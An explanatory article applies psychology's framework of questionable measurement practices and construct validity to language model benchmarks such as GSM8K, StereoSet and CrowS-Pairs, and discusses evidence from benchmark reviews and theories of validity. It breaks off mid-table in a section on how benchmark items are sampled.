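# Questionable measurement practices: applying psychology's measurement questions to language model benchmarks

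## What are questionable measurement practices, and what do psychology's six questions ask?

Questionable measurement practices are decisions by researchers that raise doubts about whether they measured what they claim to have measured. The term comes from psychology. *Measurement Schmeasurement* (Flake and Fried, 2020) introduced it, along with six questions that researchers can answer in print so that readers can judge the measurement. Researchers evaluate and compare language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers cite benchmark scores as evidence that a model can reason, write code or give safe answers, and each score depends on choices similar to those a psychologist makes when picking and scoring a questionnaire.

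Flake and Fried's main example is depression, which can't be observed directly, so clinicians and researchers infer it from answers to questionnaires. If every team testing a treatment for depression recruited more patients, preregistered its study (filed the analysis plan before seeing any data) and stopped hunting through the data for a favourable result, the statistics would be sounder. But if the questionnaire measured something other than depression, a larger trial would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Clinicians who trust a poor measure will withhold treatment from some people who need it and prescribe drugs with side effects to others who don't need them.

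Depression here is a construct, an abstract attribute that nobody can observe directly. The questionnaire is a measure, the instrument that produces a number for the construct, and each question on it is an item. Operationalization is turning a defined construct into concrete tasks and scoring rules. Flake, Pek and Hehman (2017), in *Construct Validation in Social and Personality Research*, give life satisfaction as an example. Researchers often administer the five items of the Satisfaction with Life Scale, score the answers, and then treat the score as the person's life satisfaction in their analysis and conclusions. Whether this is justified depends on construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the named construct. Scholars disagree about what validity is, and Flake and Fried don't choose among the theories.

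Flake and colleagues describe three phases of gathering such evidence. Researchers first define the construct and decide what content a measure of it must cover. Next, they examine the items' statistical properties, such as whether answers to different items correlate as the theory predicts. Finally, they test whether scores correlate with measures of related constructs or predict the outcomes they should. The order matters because a correlation between two scores means little if nobody has established what either score reflects.

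### How the practices differ from p-hacking

Psychologists already used the term "questionable research practices" for getting a desired result by exploiting ambiguity about what is acceptable. The best known is p-hacking, which means analysing the data in several ways and reporting the version whose p-value falls below the threshold for statistical significance.

Researchers can p-hack through their choice of measure. A ten-item questionnaire yields 2<sup>10</sup> − 1 = 1,023 different sum scores, because a researcher can include or leave out each item and only the empty selection gives no score. Someone who tries many of these scores and reports the one that gives a significant result has p-hacked. Flake and Fried cite a demonstration by Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn that having two items to choose from instead of one can considerably raise the rate of false positives. Choices like these,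 which can change the result, are called researcher degrees of freedom.

A study can be free of p-hacking and still have a measurement problem. For example, a researcher might write six questions about anger in one afternoon, preregister a single sum score and report the result whatever it turns out to be. The researcher would not have p-hacked, but readers would still have no grounds for thinking that the six questions measure anger.

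Using the label does not imply that anyone cheated. Flake and Fried list ignorance and negligence as possible causes alongside misrepresentation, and Flake's later lecture, *Next Generation Methodological Reform*, describes the practices as a lack of information, not evidence of fraud. The lecture separates justification, the reason for each decision, from transparency, the reporting of all decisions. Researchers can be transparent without justifying their decisions, for example by listing every item they dropped without explaining why. The term has since entered the glossary of FORRT, an open-science project. Kocalar's entry, *Questionable Measurement Practices (QMP)*, also counts a failure to address construct validity among the sources of doubt, which makes the category somewhat wider than missing information.

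### Four kinds of validity

A bad measure most obviously damages construct validity. Flake and Fried argue that it also damages other types of validity, using the four types from Shadish, Cook and Campbell's 2002 book on experimental design. The depression trial can illustrate all four.

Internal validity is how well a study's design supports causal claims. Suppose depression scores fall further in a therapy group than in a waiting group. Therapy may have reduced the patients' depression, or it may have taught them to read the items differently, so that the same feelings now produce a lower score. To tell these apart, a reader needs to know whether the questionnaire measured depression the same way in both groups and at both the start and end of the study.

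External validity is about whether a finding holds for other people and settings. A measure that works only in some populations threatens it. A questionnaire that worked well among students may work differently among elderly hospital patients, and readers cannot judge this risk without knowing the questionnaire's history.

Undisclosed scoring choices threaten statistical-conclusion validity, which is the correctness of what researchers infer from a statistical analysis. When no effect exists, a single test at the usual threshold gives a false positive one time in twenty. Ten independent tests give at least one false positive with probability 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. The inflation is smaller when scores share items, because the tests are then not independent, but a reader who is told about only one of the ten scores cannot correct for it. Most of the debate about questionable research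 practices has concerned this kind of validity, which is why Flake and Fried call questionable measurement practices a broader category.

The remaining type is construct validity, which in this scheme covers how researchers operationalized their constructs. If the trial's researchers report a depression score but omit the items, readers can't check whether the items measure depression. Most of them might be about sleep and appetite, in which case a high score might reflect physical illness.

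### The six questions and the evidence from psychology

The first question is "What is your construct?", because every later choice depends on the answer and almost any measure can seem suitable for a vague construct. Flake and Fried ask researchers to define the construct, explain the theory behind it, and then make it specific enough to measure. They cite reviews of research on giftedness, charisma and control, which all found that researchers often define the construct badly.

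"Why and how did you select your measure?" is a pressing question in psychology because researchers have so many to choose from, including at least 280 scales for depression and at least 65 for emotions, 19 of them for anger. A measure's name is not a reliable guide to what it assesses. The jingle fallacy is the assumption that two measures assess the same thing because their names match, and the jangle fallacy is the assumption that they assess different things because their names differ. Grit and conscientiousness may be an example of the jangle fallacy, since a large meta-analysis found a correlation of .84 between measures of the two. The choice of scale can also change a finding. In one meta-analysis, the correlation between loneliness and extraversion ranged from −.44 to −.19 depending on the scales used.

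Answering the question "What measure did you use to operationalize the construct?" requires reporting where the instrument came from, how many items it had, their wording, the response format, the version, and how participants encountered it. For some measures, such as reaction times, it also requires reporting the hardware and software. Naming the measure is not enough. The Hamilton Rating Scale for Depression, for example, has versions with 6, 17, 21, 24 and 29 items and numerous translations.

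Authors often leave these facts out. Flake and colleagues drew a random sample of articles published in 2014 in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, widely regarded as the leading journal in its field. They excluded research syntheses, theoretical papers and scale-development papers, and coded the remaining 35. These contained 500 distinct measures, including 433 scales made of items. Authors gave no source for 40% of the scales and no number of items for 19%. They did not report the response scale for 9%, so readers could not tell whether participants had answered yes or no or had picked a point from one to seven.

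The question "How did you quantify your measure?" is about how researchers turn answers into a number. They may reverse the scoring of negatively worded items, merge answer categories, drop items, and then average what remains or estimate a score with a statistical model. Each step can be reasonable and still change the resulting number. Flake and Fried's most striking example is the competitive reaction time task, a laboratory task from aggression research. Elson and colleagues found that researchers had quantified its results in over 150 different ways across 130 publications, so some publications must have used more than one.

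Flake and Fried place that example under "Did you modify the scale? And if so, how and why?", because changing the scoring after data collection modifies the scale. Changes before data collection include new wording, extra or missing items and different answer options. Validity evidence for the original scale does not automatically apply to a modified one. In the 2014 sample, authors cited an earlier source for 230 of the scales and had altered 19% of those. Flake and colleagues also found 22 scales that authors had made by combining others, and for 18 of them the only justification was coefficient alpha. This statistic rises when the items in a scale correlate with one another, which they can do without measuring the intended construct.

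The last question is "Did you create a measure on the fly?" Researchers who create a new measure have no earlier decisions to follow, so they must answer all the other questions afresh and explain why no existing measure would do. Shaw and colleagues examined the scales in Many Labs 2, a large project in which many laboratories repeated earlier psychology studies. Of its 43 item-based scales, 34 appeared to be ad hoc, meaning that the studies' authors had created them and used them without supporting validity information. This is especially awkward for replication research because a laboratory that reuses an untested scale can reproduce a result without establishing what the result is about. In emotion research, Weidman and colleagues coded 356 uses of measures and found that 69% came with no reference to prior research or systematic development.

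These figures describe what authors reported, which is less than what they knew. Flake and colleagues coded only the Method sections of their articles, so they did not count evidence printed elsewhere, and they assumed that authors had invented any scale without a stated source. Their sample also comes from one journal in one year. However, Flake and Fried cite two studies of common measures in social and personality psychology, which found that measures with less published validity evidence were less likely to perform well on new data. When an article reports no validity evidence for a scale, that is therefore some reason to suspect that the evidence is lacking, though a weak one for any single scale.

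Flake and Fried offer their questions as a guide to disclosure, and they write that thorough answers do "not automatically make study inferences valid". A researcher who invents a scale, tests nothing and says so has fully answered the last question, because Flake and Fried ask for that admission when no validity evidence exists. The scale may still be worthless, but readers can see this and discount the conclusion. The questions also do not prescribe a best way to measure anything. Flake and Fried expect that three reviewers might hold three views on how to measure depression, and they want those reviewers to have something definite to argue about. Whether disclosure leads to better measurement is an empirical question.

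### The parts of a benchmark

GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school mathematics word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a measure of "multi-step mathematical reasoning". In psychology's terms, that reasoning is the construct, and each word problem is an item.

A model receives each benchmark item in a prompt, the full text that the evaluator sends, which may also include instructions, a required answer format or a few worked examples. An evaluation harness is the software that assembles the prompts, sends them to the model, collects the answers and scores them. The developers of one widely used harness, the Language Model Evaluation Harness, explain in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) that researchers who adopt a benchmark typically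 have to reimplement it for their own models and code, and that details are easily lost when they do. Two teams can therefore report scores under the same benchmark name after running different procedures, just as two clinics can both report Hamilton scores from questionnaires of different lengths.

The metric is the rule that turns answers into a number. GSM8K uses exact match, which counts a model's final answer as correct only if it equals the reference answer. Rules this strict exist because of what Biderman and colleagues call the Key Problem. A model can word the same correct answer in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognizing that two wordings mean the same thing are language models, the same kind of system being tested. Evaluators get around this by restricting the possible answers, as in multiple choice, by using a model as grader despite its flaws, or by paying people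 to judge. When they restrict the answers, the harness still has to find the answer in the model's output. If it looks for "18" and the model wrote "eighteen", a correct solution may score zero.

The evaluator then combines the item scores, usually into a percentage. A leaderboard ranks models by that percentage, or by an average over several benchmarks, and many readers see only this ranking. Psychological studies have no close equivalent, because researchers rarely publish a questionnaire to rank named participants.

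Government bodies have begun to describe benchmarks in terms that a psychologist would recognize. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls automated benchmark evaluations "a common measurement instrument" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which introduces its draft guidelines. The draft covers defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, then running the evaluation, then analysing and reporting the results, which is close to the order of the first four questions. A network of public bodies from ten jurisdictions, including the United States, the European Union and Japan, completed its first best practice document in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

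*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to state a "measurement construct" in advance and define it precisely. It divides what Flake and Fried would call administration into three kinds of settings. Task settings govern how the model receives items and how it may solve them, inference settings govern how it generates output (for instance, how much it reasons before answering), and scoring settings govern how its output is marked. The document also says that evaluators who adjust the procedure over successive runs should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results, which is close to Flake and Fried's fifth question. It has no counterpart to the sixth because it covers existing evaluations and not how to build new ones.

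Flake and Fried wrote their questions for psychologists and did not apply them to benchmarks. The last column of the table applies them by analogy, using the parts of a benchmark described above.

| Question | What Flake and Fried ask authors to report | Counterpart for a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What is your construct? | A definition of the construct, and the theories and research that support it | The ability or behaviour that the score is supposed to represent, with a definition and its limits |
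| 2. Why and how did you select your measure? | The reasons for the choice, and existing validity evidence | Why this benchmark and not another with a similar name, and what evidence links its scores to the construct |
| 3. What measure did you use to operationalize the construct? | The measure, how participants took it, and how it matches the construct | The items and their version, the full prompt, the harness, and the task and inference settings |
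| 4. How did you quantify your measure? | How answers became codes, which items entered each score, how the score was calculated, and all analyses, including psychometric ones | How the harness extracts answers, the metric, any excluded items, and the averaging over items, runs or benchmarks that produces a leaderboard position |
| 5. Did you modify the scale? And if so, how and why? | Every change, whether it came before or after data collection, and the justification | Changed prompts, shortened or translated item sets, corrected answer keys and new answer formats, and whether the evaluator had already seen scores |
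| 6. Did you create a measure on the fly? | Why no existing measure would do, full details of the new one, and its validity evidence or a statement that there is none | Why a new benchmark was necessary, how its authors made and checked the items, and what supports reading its scores as intended |

The analogy is weakest in the last row. In the psychology articles that Flake and colleagues coded, researchers used the measure to study some other question, and making one up was a shortcut. In machine learning, a new benchmark is often the main contribution of a paper, so researchers have the space and a motive to describe it at length.

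### The main evidence on benchmarks

Most of the systematic evidence on how benchmark authors handle these matters comes from a review by Bean and colleagues. They started with 46,114 articles from three machine learning conferences (ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS, 2018 to 2024) and three natural language processing conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2020 to 2024). Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" narrowed these to 2,189. They then used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to screen the titles and abstracts. This removed 1,251 articles that did not implement a benchmark, 92 that needed audio, video or other material beyond text and images, and 324 whose main purpose was something else. Human reviewers kept 445 of the remaining 522.

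The automatic step could have excluded relevant papers, so the team sorted a random 50 of the 2,189 articles by hand. The model had kept eight of the nine that belonged in the review and two that did not. One miss in nine is reassuring, but nine papers is a small sample for estimating how many relevant papers the model excluded overall.

Twenty-nine experts in machine learning and natural language processing then read the papers, with each paper going to a reviewer who knew the area. For each paper, they answered a fixed list of questions, called a codebook, about the benchmark's phenomenon (Bean and colleagues' word for the construct), its task, its metric and its authors' claims. The questions covered, for example, whether the paper defines the phenomenon, how its authors chose the items, and whether they argue for the benchmark's validity. Bean and colleagues based the codebook on earlier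 writing about validity, not on Flake and Fried, so it only partly matches the six questions.

Normally one reviewer coded a paper. A second person sorted the answers into standard categories, which is not the same as an independent reading. For a random 46 papers, however, two reviewers did work separately, and the team measured their agreement with the Brennan–Prediger kappa:

κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

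P<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases in which the two reviewers agreed, and k is the number of possible answers. The statistic is 1 when the reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as two people picking answers at random would. Across 30 questions, the reviewers agreed in 68.1% of cases and the statistic averaged .524, which Bean and colleagues call moderate.

Agreement on individual questions varied widely around the mean. Reviewers nearly always agreed on whether a task looked like a plausible test of the phenomenon (.927), and fairly often on whether the paper compared models with people (.610). They agreed 54% of the time on whether the paper explicitly defined its phenomenon, which for a yes-or-no question gives a kappa of .073. Even that figure may overstate their agreement, because the formula assumes that both answers are equally likely by chance, and two reviewers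 who both lean towards "yes" will agree more than half the time by luck. Agreement was also low on whether a definition was contested (.317) and on how authors had sampled their items (.122), although the team counted two sets of answers to the sampling question as agreeing if they overlapped by about a third or more.

The review's percentages on definitions and sampling are therefore less certain than its percentages on more factual matters. Bean and colleagues take the low agreement on interpretive questions as a sign that the codebook needs sharper definitions, but the reviewed papers may also be unclear. If two specialists can read the same article and disagree about whether it defines what it measures, the definition is probably hard to find.

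The two reviews also cover different kinds of papers, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Bean and colleagues included only articles that introduce a benchmark or substantially change one, while Flake and colleagues studied articles that use scales and excluded those whose purpose was to develop one. The benchmark review also provides little information about how companies choose benchmarks for model announcements or adapt them beforehand, which is where the second and fifth questions apply most directly.

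Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their search of conference proceedings also misses benchmarks that companies release without peer review and those published in specialist venues. In their codebook, 33 entries have only industry authors and 230 have only academic authors. GSM8K, their worked example, came out as an OpenAI preprint, so their search could not have found it.

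## What construct does a benchmark claim to measure?

GSM8K's items need only basic arithmetic, but its developers also recommend the benchmark for probing the informal reasoning of language models. They attribute its difficulty to a mix of reading comprehension and logical reasoning. A reader could therefore take a high score as evidence of skill at school mathematics or, much more broadly, of reasoning in general. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a measure of school mathematics but want more clarity when interpretations extend to logical reasoning. Flake and Fried would have authors decide what they intend to measure before they choose or write any items.

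### How often authors define the construct

Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the articles they reviewed defined the phenomenon that the benchmark was meant to measure. Of these articles, 52.2% defined a phenomenon whose meaning is widely agreed, so only about 41% of all the articles did so. The other 47.8% of the articles with a definition dealt with a contested phenomenon, which has many competing definitions or no clear one. "Harmlessness", a target of some benchmarks for safe behaviour, is an example.

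The counts in the review's codebook cover every entry, with or without a definition, and include 225 contested phenomena and 203 agreed ones. Both results can hold if papers omit the definition more often when the phenomenon is contested, which is when readers need it most. All these figures are rough because, for most papers, they depend on one reviewer's reading.

Authors can still measure a contested construct if they pick one meaning and state it. Bean and colleagues suggest also stating what the construct excludes, for example that repeating a memorized answer does not count as reasoning.

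Benchmark authors treated their phenomenon as a composite of parts in 61.2% of cases and as a single whole in 36.5%. Finding a route across a two-dimensional map is an ability that authors can test alone. "Agentic capabilities", by contrast, may include recognizing what a user wants and producing output in a required format, so two models with opposite strengths can get the same total score. Bean and colleagues therefore recommend a separate score for each part. The codebook has 261 entries in which authors already measured the parts separately and 46 in which they did not.

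Reviewers also judged whether each paper's claims stayed within its own definitions, and answered yes for 435 entries and no for 18. This counts against the idea that benchmark papers routinely overclaim. However, the test is easy to pass when a definition is loose, because almost any result falls within the scope of a term like "reasoning".

### Four levels between an idea and a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluating generative AI is a social science measurement problem. To address how tight a definition must be, they adapt a four-level framework by the political scientists Adcock and Collier. The background concept is everything people mean by a term. The systematized concept is an explicit formulation, which must explain how the concept causes, or consists of, observable things. Measurement instruments are the procedures and materials that produce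 numbers, such as annotator instructions and scoring rules. The measurements are those numbers.

Their main example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept takes in every group and every sense of "demeaning". An evaluator might narrow it to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and adopt a published definition that mentions dehumanizing associations and threats to people's dignity. Two readers could still apply that definition differently. So the evaluator turns to research in fields such as sociolinguistics and finds specific patterns, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. Each pattern *k* gets an indicator, n<sub>k</sub>, which is the number of times it occurs in an output. The extent of demeaning text in that output is then the sum:

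D = n<sub>1</sub> + n<sub>2</sub> + … + n<sub>K</sub>

The concept is now systematized. The evaluator then operationalizes it by deciding whether sociolinguists, members of the groups or paid crowdworkers will count the patterns, writing guidelines for them and running pilot studies. Finally, the evaluator applies the finished instrument to a sample of outputs to get the measurements.

Wallach and colleagues keep the systematized concept separate from the instrument because finding errors in each requires different people. Someone with a disability might point out that the list omits a familiar pattern, calling disabled people "inspirational". They can make this objection to the concept without knowing anything about the software. A bug that leaves one indicator out of the sum is a fault in the instrument, and an engineer can fix it without revisiting the definition. Writing the sum down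 also shows that it gives a comparison with an object the same weight as a comparison with a disease, a choice that a critic may dislike.

Wallach and colleagues argue that machine learning researchers often appear to jump from the background concept straight to the instrument. The 78.2% figure does not refute them, because a paper can define its phenomenon in a sentence without connecting that definition to anything observable. However, they support their claim with cases rather than a count. They also grant that mathematics benchmarks involve some light systematization, such as deciding whether to score final answers or the steps leading to them. Even so, the benchmarks start from different definitions. MATH's developers refer to problem-solving, while FrontierMath's developers refer to AI's possible contributions to mathematical research.

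### Two benchmarks for stereotyping

Wallach and colleagues' clearest cases are StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping in language models. *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) defines a stereotype as "an over-generalized belief about a particular group of people". Crowdworkers in the United States received a term for a group, such as a profession or an ethnicity, and wrote a short context with three ways to complete or continue it: one stereotypical, one anti-stereotypical and one unrelated. Five other workers labelled each completion, and Nadeem and colleagues kept the 83% of sets on which at least three agreed. The finished dataset has 16,995 sets. A model's stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which it assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical option than to the anti-stereotypical one, and the ideal score is 50.

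*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) aims to measure explicit expressions of stereotypes about historically disadvantaged groups in the United States. Crowdworkers wrote a sentence that expressed or violated a stereotype about one of these groups, then copied the sentence, replacing the group with an advantaged one. The resulting 1,508 pairs cover nine types of bias. Here too the score is the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the more stereotyping sentence, and the ideal score is 50.

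Neither definition specified how crowdworkers should treat a true generalization, so they had to rely on their own ideas of a stereotype, which can conflict. One StereoSet item has the context "Afghanistan shares a border with Pakistan" and the continuation "Most people there are Muslim". A model that prefers this continuation may simply have learned a fact about Afghanistan.

Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) show how far the problem extends in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*. The title comes from a StereoSet item that is labelled as being about race and begins with a remark about liking Norwegian salmon. The model then chooses between a sentence about an exchange student who stars in art shows and plays and one about an exchange student who stars in the football team. It is hard to say which racial stereotype either sentence expresses. A CrowS-Pairs item contrasts a bet on a Scottish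 horse with a bet on an American one, although Blodgett and colleagues note that no oppressive relation exists between the two countries' horses.

Blodgett and colleagues read items from four benchmarks, listed the kinds of fault they found, and labelled a random sample of 100 items from each of the larger datasets. They estimated that 3% of pairs in CrowS-Pairs had none of the faults. In StereoSet, the same was true of 6% of items that fill a blank within a sentence and 0% of items that continue a context. This standard is strict, since even typing errors count as faults. When they ignored such basic errors of language and consistency, the shares rose only to 7%, 10% and 9%, respectively. Most items therefore had a deeper problem, such as an unclear target or a statement that is not a stereotype.

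These estimates come from small samples and the judgement of four of the paper's authors. Blodgett, Wallach and Alexandra Olteanu co-wrote both the critique and *Position*, and another team might make different judgements. However, Blodgett and colleagues looked for any clear definition of stereotyping rather than marking items against one they favoured, and many of their examples need no expertise to assess.

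Nangia and colleagues, who developed CrowS-Pairs, asked annotators to validate samples from both their dataset and StereoSet. They found that 80% of the CrowS-Pairs examples passed, compared with 62% for StereoSet, and concluded that CrowS-Pairs was substantially more reliable. Blodgett and colleagues' estimates show no comparable advantage. Annotators can agree that a sentence sounds like a stereotype without sharing a definition of what a stereotype is, so adding annotators would not have supplied the missing definition.

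### Earlier versions of the criticism

Wallach had made a similar argument about automated decisions in *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019), which observed that computer scientists tend to treat a construct and its operationalization as the same thing. One of its examples is COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. The program's documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which depends on policing as well as on the defendant. Jacobs and Wallach also argued that rival mathematical definitions of fairness often express different ideas of what fairness is. These are disagreements about values, which better mathematics won't settle.

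In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) examined ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and GLUE, a set of language tasks, both of which researchers had treated as tests of general ability in vision or language. They reasoned that developers of such tests would have chosen the tasks systematically or from a theory of the ability, but the tasks looked more like samples of convenience, built from whatever the developers had to hand. They concluded that no fixed dataset can measure a general-purpose capability, however carefully someone defines the capability. That goes further than Wallach and colleagues, who think evaluators can measure abstract concepts if they systematize them first.

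### Three accounts of what makes a measure valid

Stating a construct precisely does not establish what would make a score a valid measure of it. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) gave an influential answer in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, the article that established the term "construct validity". They wrote that to make clear what something is means to set out the laws in which it occurs, and they called a system of such laws a nomological network. The laws may connect constructs to one another, constructs to observations, or observations to one another. Some must involve observations, or nobody could test the theory.

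Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this with an invented test, X, whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. In further studies, X correlates .45 with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness, .68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. Because the theory of anxiety accounts for this pattern and the theory of ambition does not, they would accept the anxiety interpretation with substantial confidence, though never as proven.

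People who define a construct through different theoretical networks cannot rely on the same validation. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test is valid may convince the first that it is not. Cronbach and Meehl therefore required anyone proposing a test to state the network clearly enough for others to reject it. Flake and Fried later made a similar request for a definition and its supporting theory.

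Samuel Messick and later Michael Kane moved the emphasis from the construct to what people do with the score. On their inferential account, researchers validate an interpretation or use of a score by assembling the evidence and assumptions that support it. A college counsellor who uses a test to decide which students need help would have to defend that use, including its consequences for students whom the test misses.

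Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Test X is a valid measure of proneness to anxiety if people really differ in that proneness and those differences cause the differences in their scores. On this account, researchers should study how the attribute affects people's answers, and its correlations with other attributes are irrelevant to validity.

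### Which account suits language models?

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues for Cronbach and Meehl's account and objects that the causal account demands too much. Nobody has established that a model possesses reasoning as an internal attribute rather than producing behaviour that resembles a reasoning person's. Researchers who study models' internal workings have identified mechanisms for narrow matters such as addition or facts about a place, but not for reasoning as a whole. Freiesleben thinks it would be too restrictive to stop attributing capabilities to models, as a defender of the causal account could propose, because such language helps people describe and predict what models do.

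Freiesleben faults the inferential account for providing rules for defending a conclusion about a construct such as reasoning but little help in working out what the construct is. Kane accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need to rest on a nomological network. In a field that has not settled what its terms mean, Freiesleben thinks meaning should come first.

Borsboom and colleagues reply, in a line Freiesleben quotes, that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Suppose that models trained on more text do better on both reasoning and memory items because they have seen more similar items. The two scores would then correlate as the theory of reasoning requires, but only because of the amount of training text. Freiesleben answers that real causal structures produce systematic correlations, so agreement with the network is at least a necessary condition.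 That is slightly too strong, since Cronbach and Meehl noted that a second attribute can push two tests in opposite directions and hide a relation between them. More importantly, meeting a necessary condition does not rule out the training-text explanation, which predicts the same correlations. Freiesleben also claims that agreement partly justifies using the vocabulary of human psychology for models, which is defensible but weaker than saying that the benchmark measures reasoning.

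Those who favor the inferential account object that a well-defined construct does not justify any particular use of a benchmark. A reasoning benchmark may fit its network and still be a poor basis for choosing a model to fill in tax forms. Freiesleben accepts that his account will need ideas from Messick and Kane to address the legal and ethical implications of scores. But Wallach and colleagues list deployment decisions among the ordinary reasons for evaluating a system, so many benchmarks already need those ideas. The two accounts are compatible, because a network can define "reasoning" while a separate argument defends the use.

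According to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity with nomological networks, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. Freiesleben expects machine learning to do better because a model can easily take many more tests than human participants, who tire and leave. This makes scores easy to collect, but researchers still have to write the theory that the scores are supposed to fit.

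### Reasoning, worked through

In Freiesleben's procedure, the network comes before the benchmark. For reasoning, he borrows the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, a leading account of how human cognitive abilities are organized. It has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning in the middle and a general cognitive factor at the top. The network connects reasoning to tasks below it, such as continuing a sequence, solving a syllogism and planning several steps ahead, and to other capabilities at the same level. In his simplified example, reasoning should correlate positively with working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time, and be independent of emotional intelligence.

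A benchmark for a narrow task such as sequence continuation might include the item 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, with 21 as the correct answer. The items must represent the task fairly and must not appear in the models' training data. Benchmarks that independent teams build for the same task should give similar results. Anyone who wants to use the score as a proxy for a practical skill needs to check that it correlates with that skill.

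The reasoning score is then a weighted average of the task scores:

R = w<sub>1</sub>T<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>T<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>T<sub>n</sub>

Each T is a model's score on one narrow task, each w is that task's weight in the network, and the weights add up to 1. A benchmark made only of syllogisms would in effect give one task a weight of 1 and leave out the rest of the construct. Freiesleben assigns no numbers to the weights, and taking them from studies of people would add another assumption about how models resemble people.

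Evaluators compute R for many models, along with scores for working memory and emotional intelligence, and check whether the correlations match the network. If R rises with working memory and is unrelated to emotional intelligence, the benchmark measures reasoning relative to that network. Freiesleben also counts one model with very high reasoning and very low working memory as a mismatch. This is less convincing, because the network predicts a positive correlation across test-takers, which allows exceptions. A correlation near zero across many models would contradict the theory, but a single exception is just a reason to inspect the tests.

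Suppose instead that reasoning and emotional intelligence scores are strongly correlated. This is realistic, since *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance in ten common benchmarks across 156 models. The emotional intelligence benchmark would be at fault if its items are written puzzles that a model can solve by deduction. The reasoning benchmark would be at fault if its items depend on understanding people's motives. Or both benchmarks might be sound, and the two capabilities might go together in language models. Cronbach and Meehl saw that a researcher cannot tell from an unexpected correlation alone whether to change a test or the theory.

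Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, since methods for validating them are immature. That is a sensible start, but an evaluator who always blames the benchmark can protect any theory from any result. If other teams build emotional intelligence benchmarks with different formats and the correlation persists, faulty items become a less plausible explanation and the network needs revision. Cronbach and Meehl similarly wrote that nobody can maintain a claim about a test "in the face of recurrent negative results".

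In CHC theory, the general factor makes capabilities correlate with one another, so emotional intelligence can be independent of reasoning, as the example assumes, only if it lies outside that structure. Freiesleben also calls the unrelated capability emotional intelligence in his diagram but social intelligence in his text. A network should show whether those are the same construct.

### Starting from a theory of human cognition

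Freiesleben gives two reasons for borrowing a human theory, CHC: it is mature and has strong empirical support, and it keeps the technical meaning of "reasoning" close to the everyday one. The second reason is stronger. When a company announces that its model reasons well, readers will assume it also has the abilities that accompany reasoning in people. A network taken from human psychology lists those assumptions, so evaluators can check them one at a time.

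CHC is much less well supported as a theory of models. Researchers derived it largely from factor analyses of people's test scores, so its structure reflects how people differ. Models may differ for other reasons, such as their training data, and it is uncertain whether constructs like processing speed apply to them at all. Freiesleben concedes that reasoning may occupy a different place among a model's capabilities than among a person's, and that the network may eventually diverge from CHC.

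That concession is in tension with his second reason, because he holds that revising the network changes the meaning of the construct. If evaluators adjust the network until it fits the models, "reasoning" gradually becomes a technical term for something models do, and readers who take it in the ordinary sense will again draw the wrong conclusions. If they leave the human network alone, a persistent mismatch is useful because it identifies an everyday expectation that models do not meet. CHC is therefore more useful for checking whether the everyday word fits models than as a starting point for a theory about them. Evaluators who do revise the network could avoid confusion by renaming the construct.

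The approach also depends on having a mature theory to borrow. CHC covers cognitive abilities but not harmlessness or stereotyping, so StereoSet could not have started from it. Its developers would have had to write a small network of their own, perhaps from linguistic patterns like those Wallach and colleagues list for demeaning text. Cronbach and Meehl accepted small networks for new constructs, which have few known connections, but added that a sparse network leaves the construct's meaning imprecise. A benchmark built on such a network can therefore support only modest claims.

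## Why was this benchmark chosen?

In their second question, Flake and Fried ask authors to justify a measure by its fit to the construct and by existing validity evidence. A psychologist usually answers this once, when picking a questionnaire that someone else wrote. With benchmarks, the question applies twice, because a benchmark's author picks its items and a model's developer later picks which benchmarks to report. A good choice at one stage doesn't make up for a bad one at the other, such as items that miss most of the construct or a report that includes only the benchmarks on which the developer's model leads.

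### How authors choose the items

Nobody can write every item that would test a construct, so a benchmark's items are a sample from a much larger set of possible ones. Bean and colleagues distinguish four ways of drawing this sample. Many benchmarks use more than one, so the shares in the "used at all" column add up to more than 100%.

| Kind of sampling | How authors get the items | Example | Used at all | Used alone |
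|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience | They take a dataset that is readily accessible | The questions of an existing exam | 27.0% or 39.3% | 12.3% |
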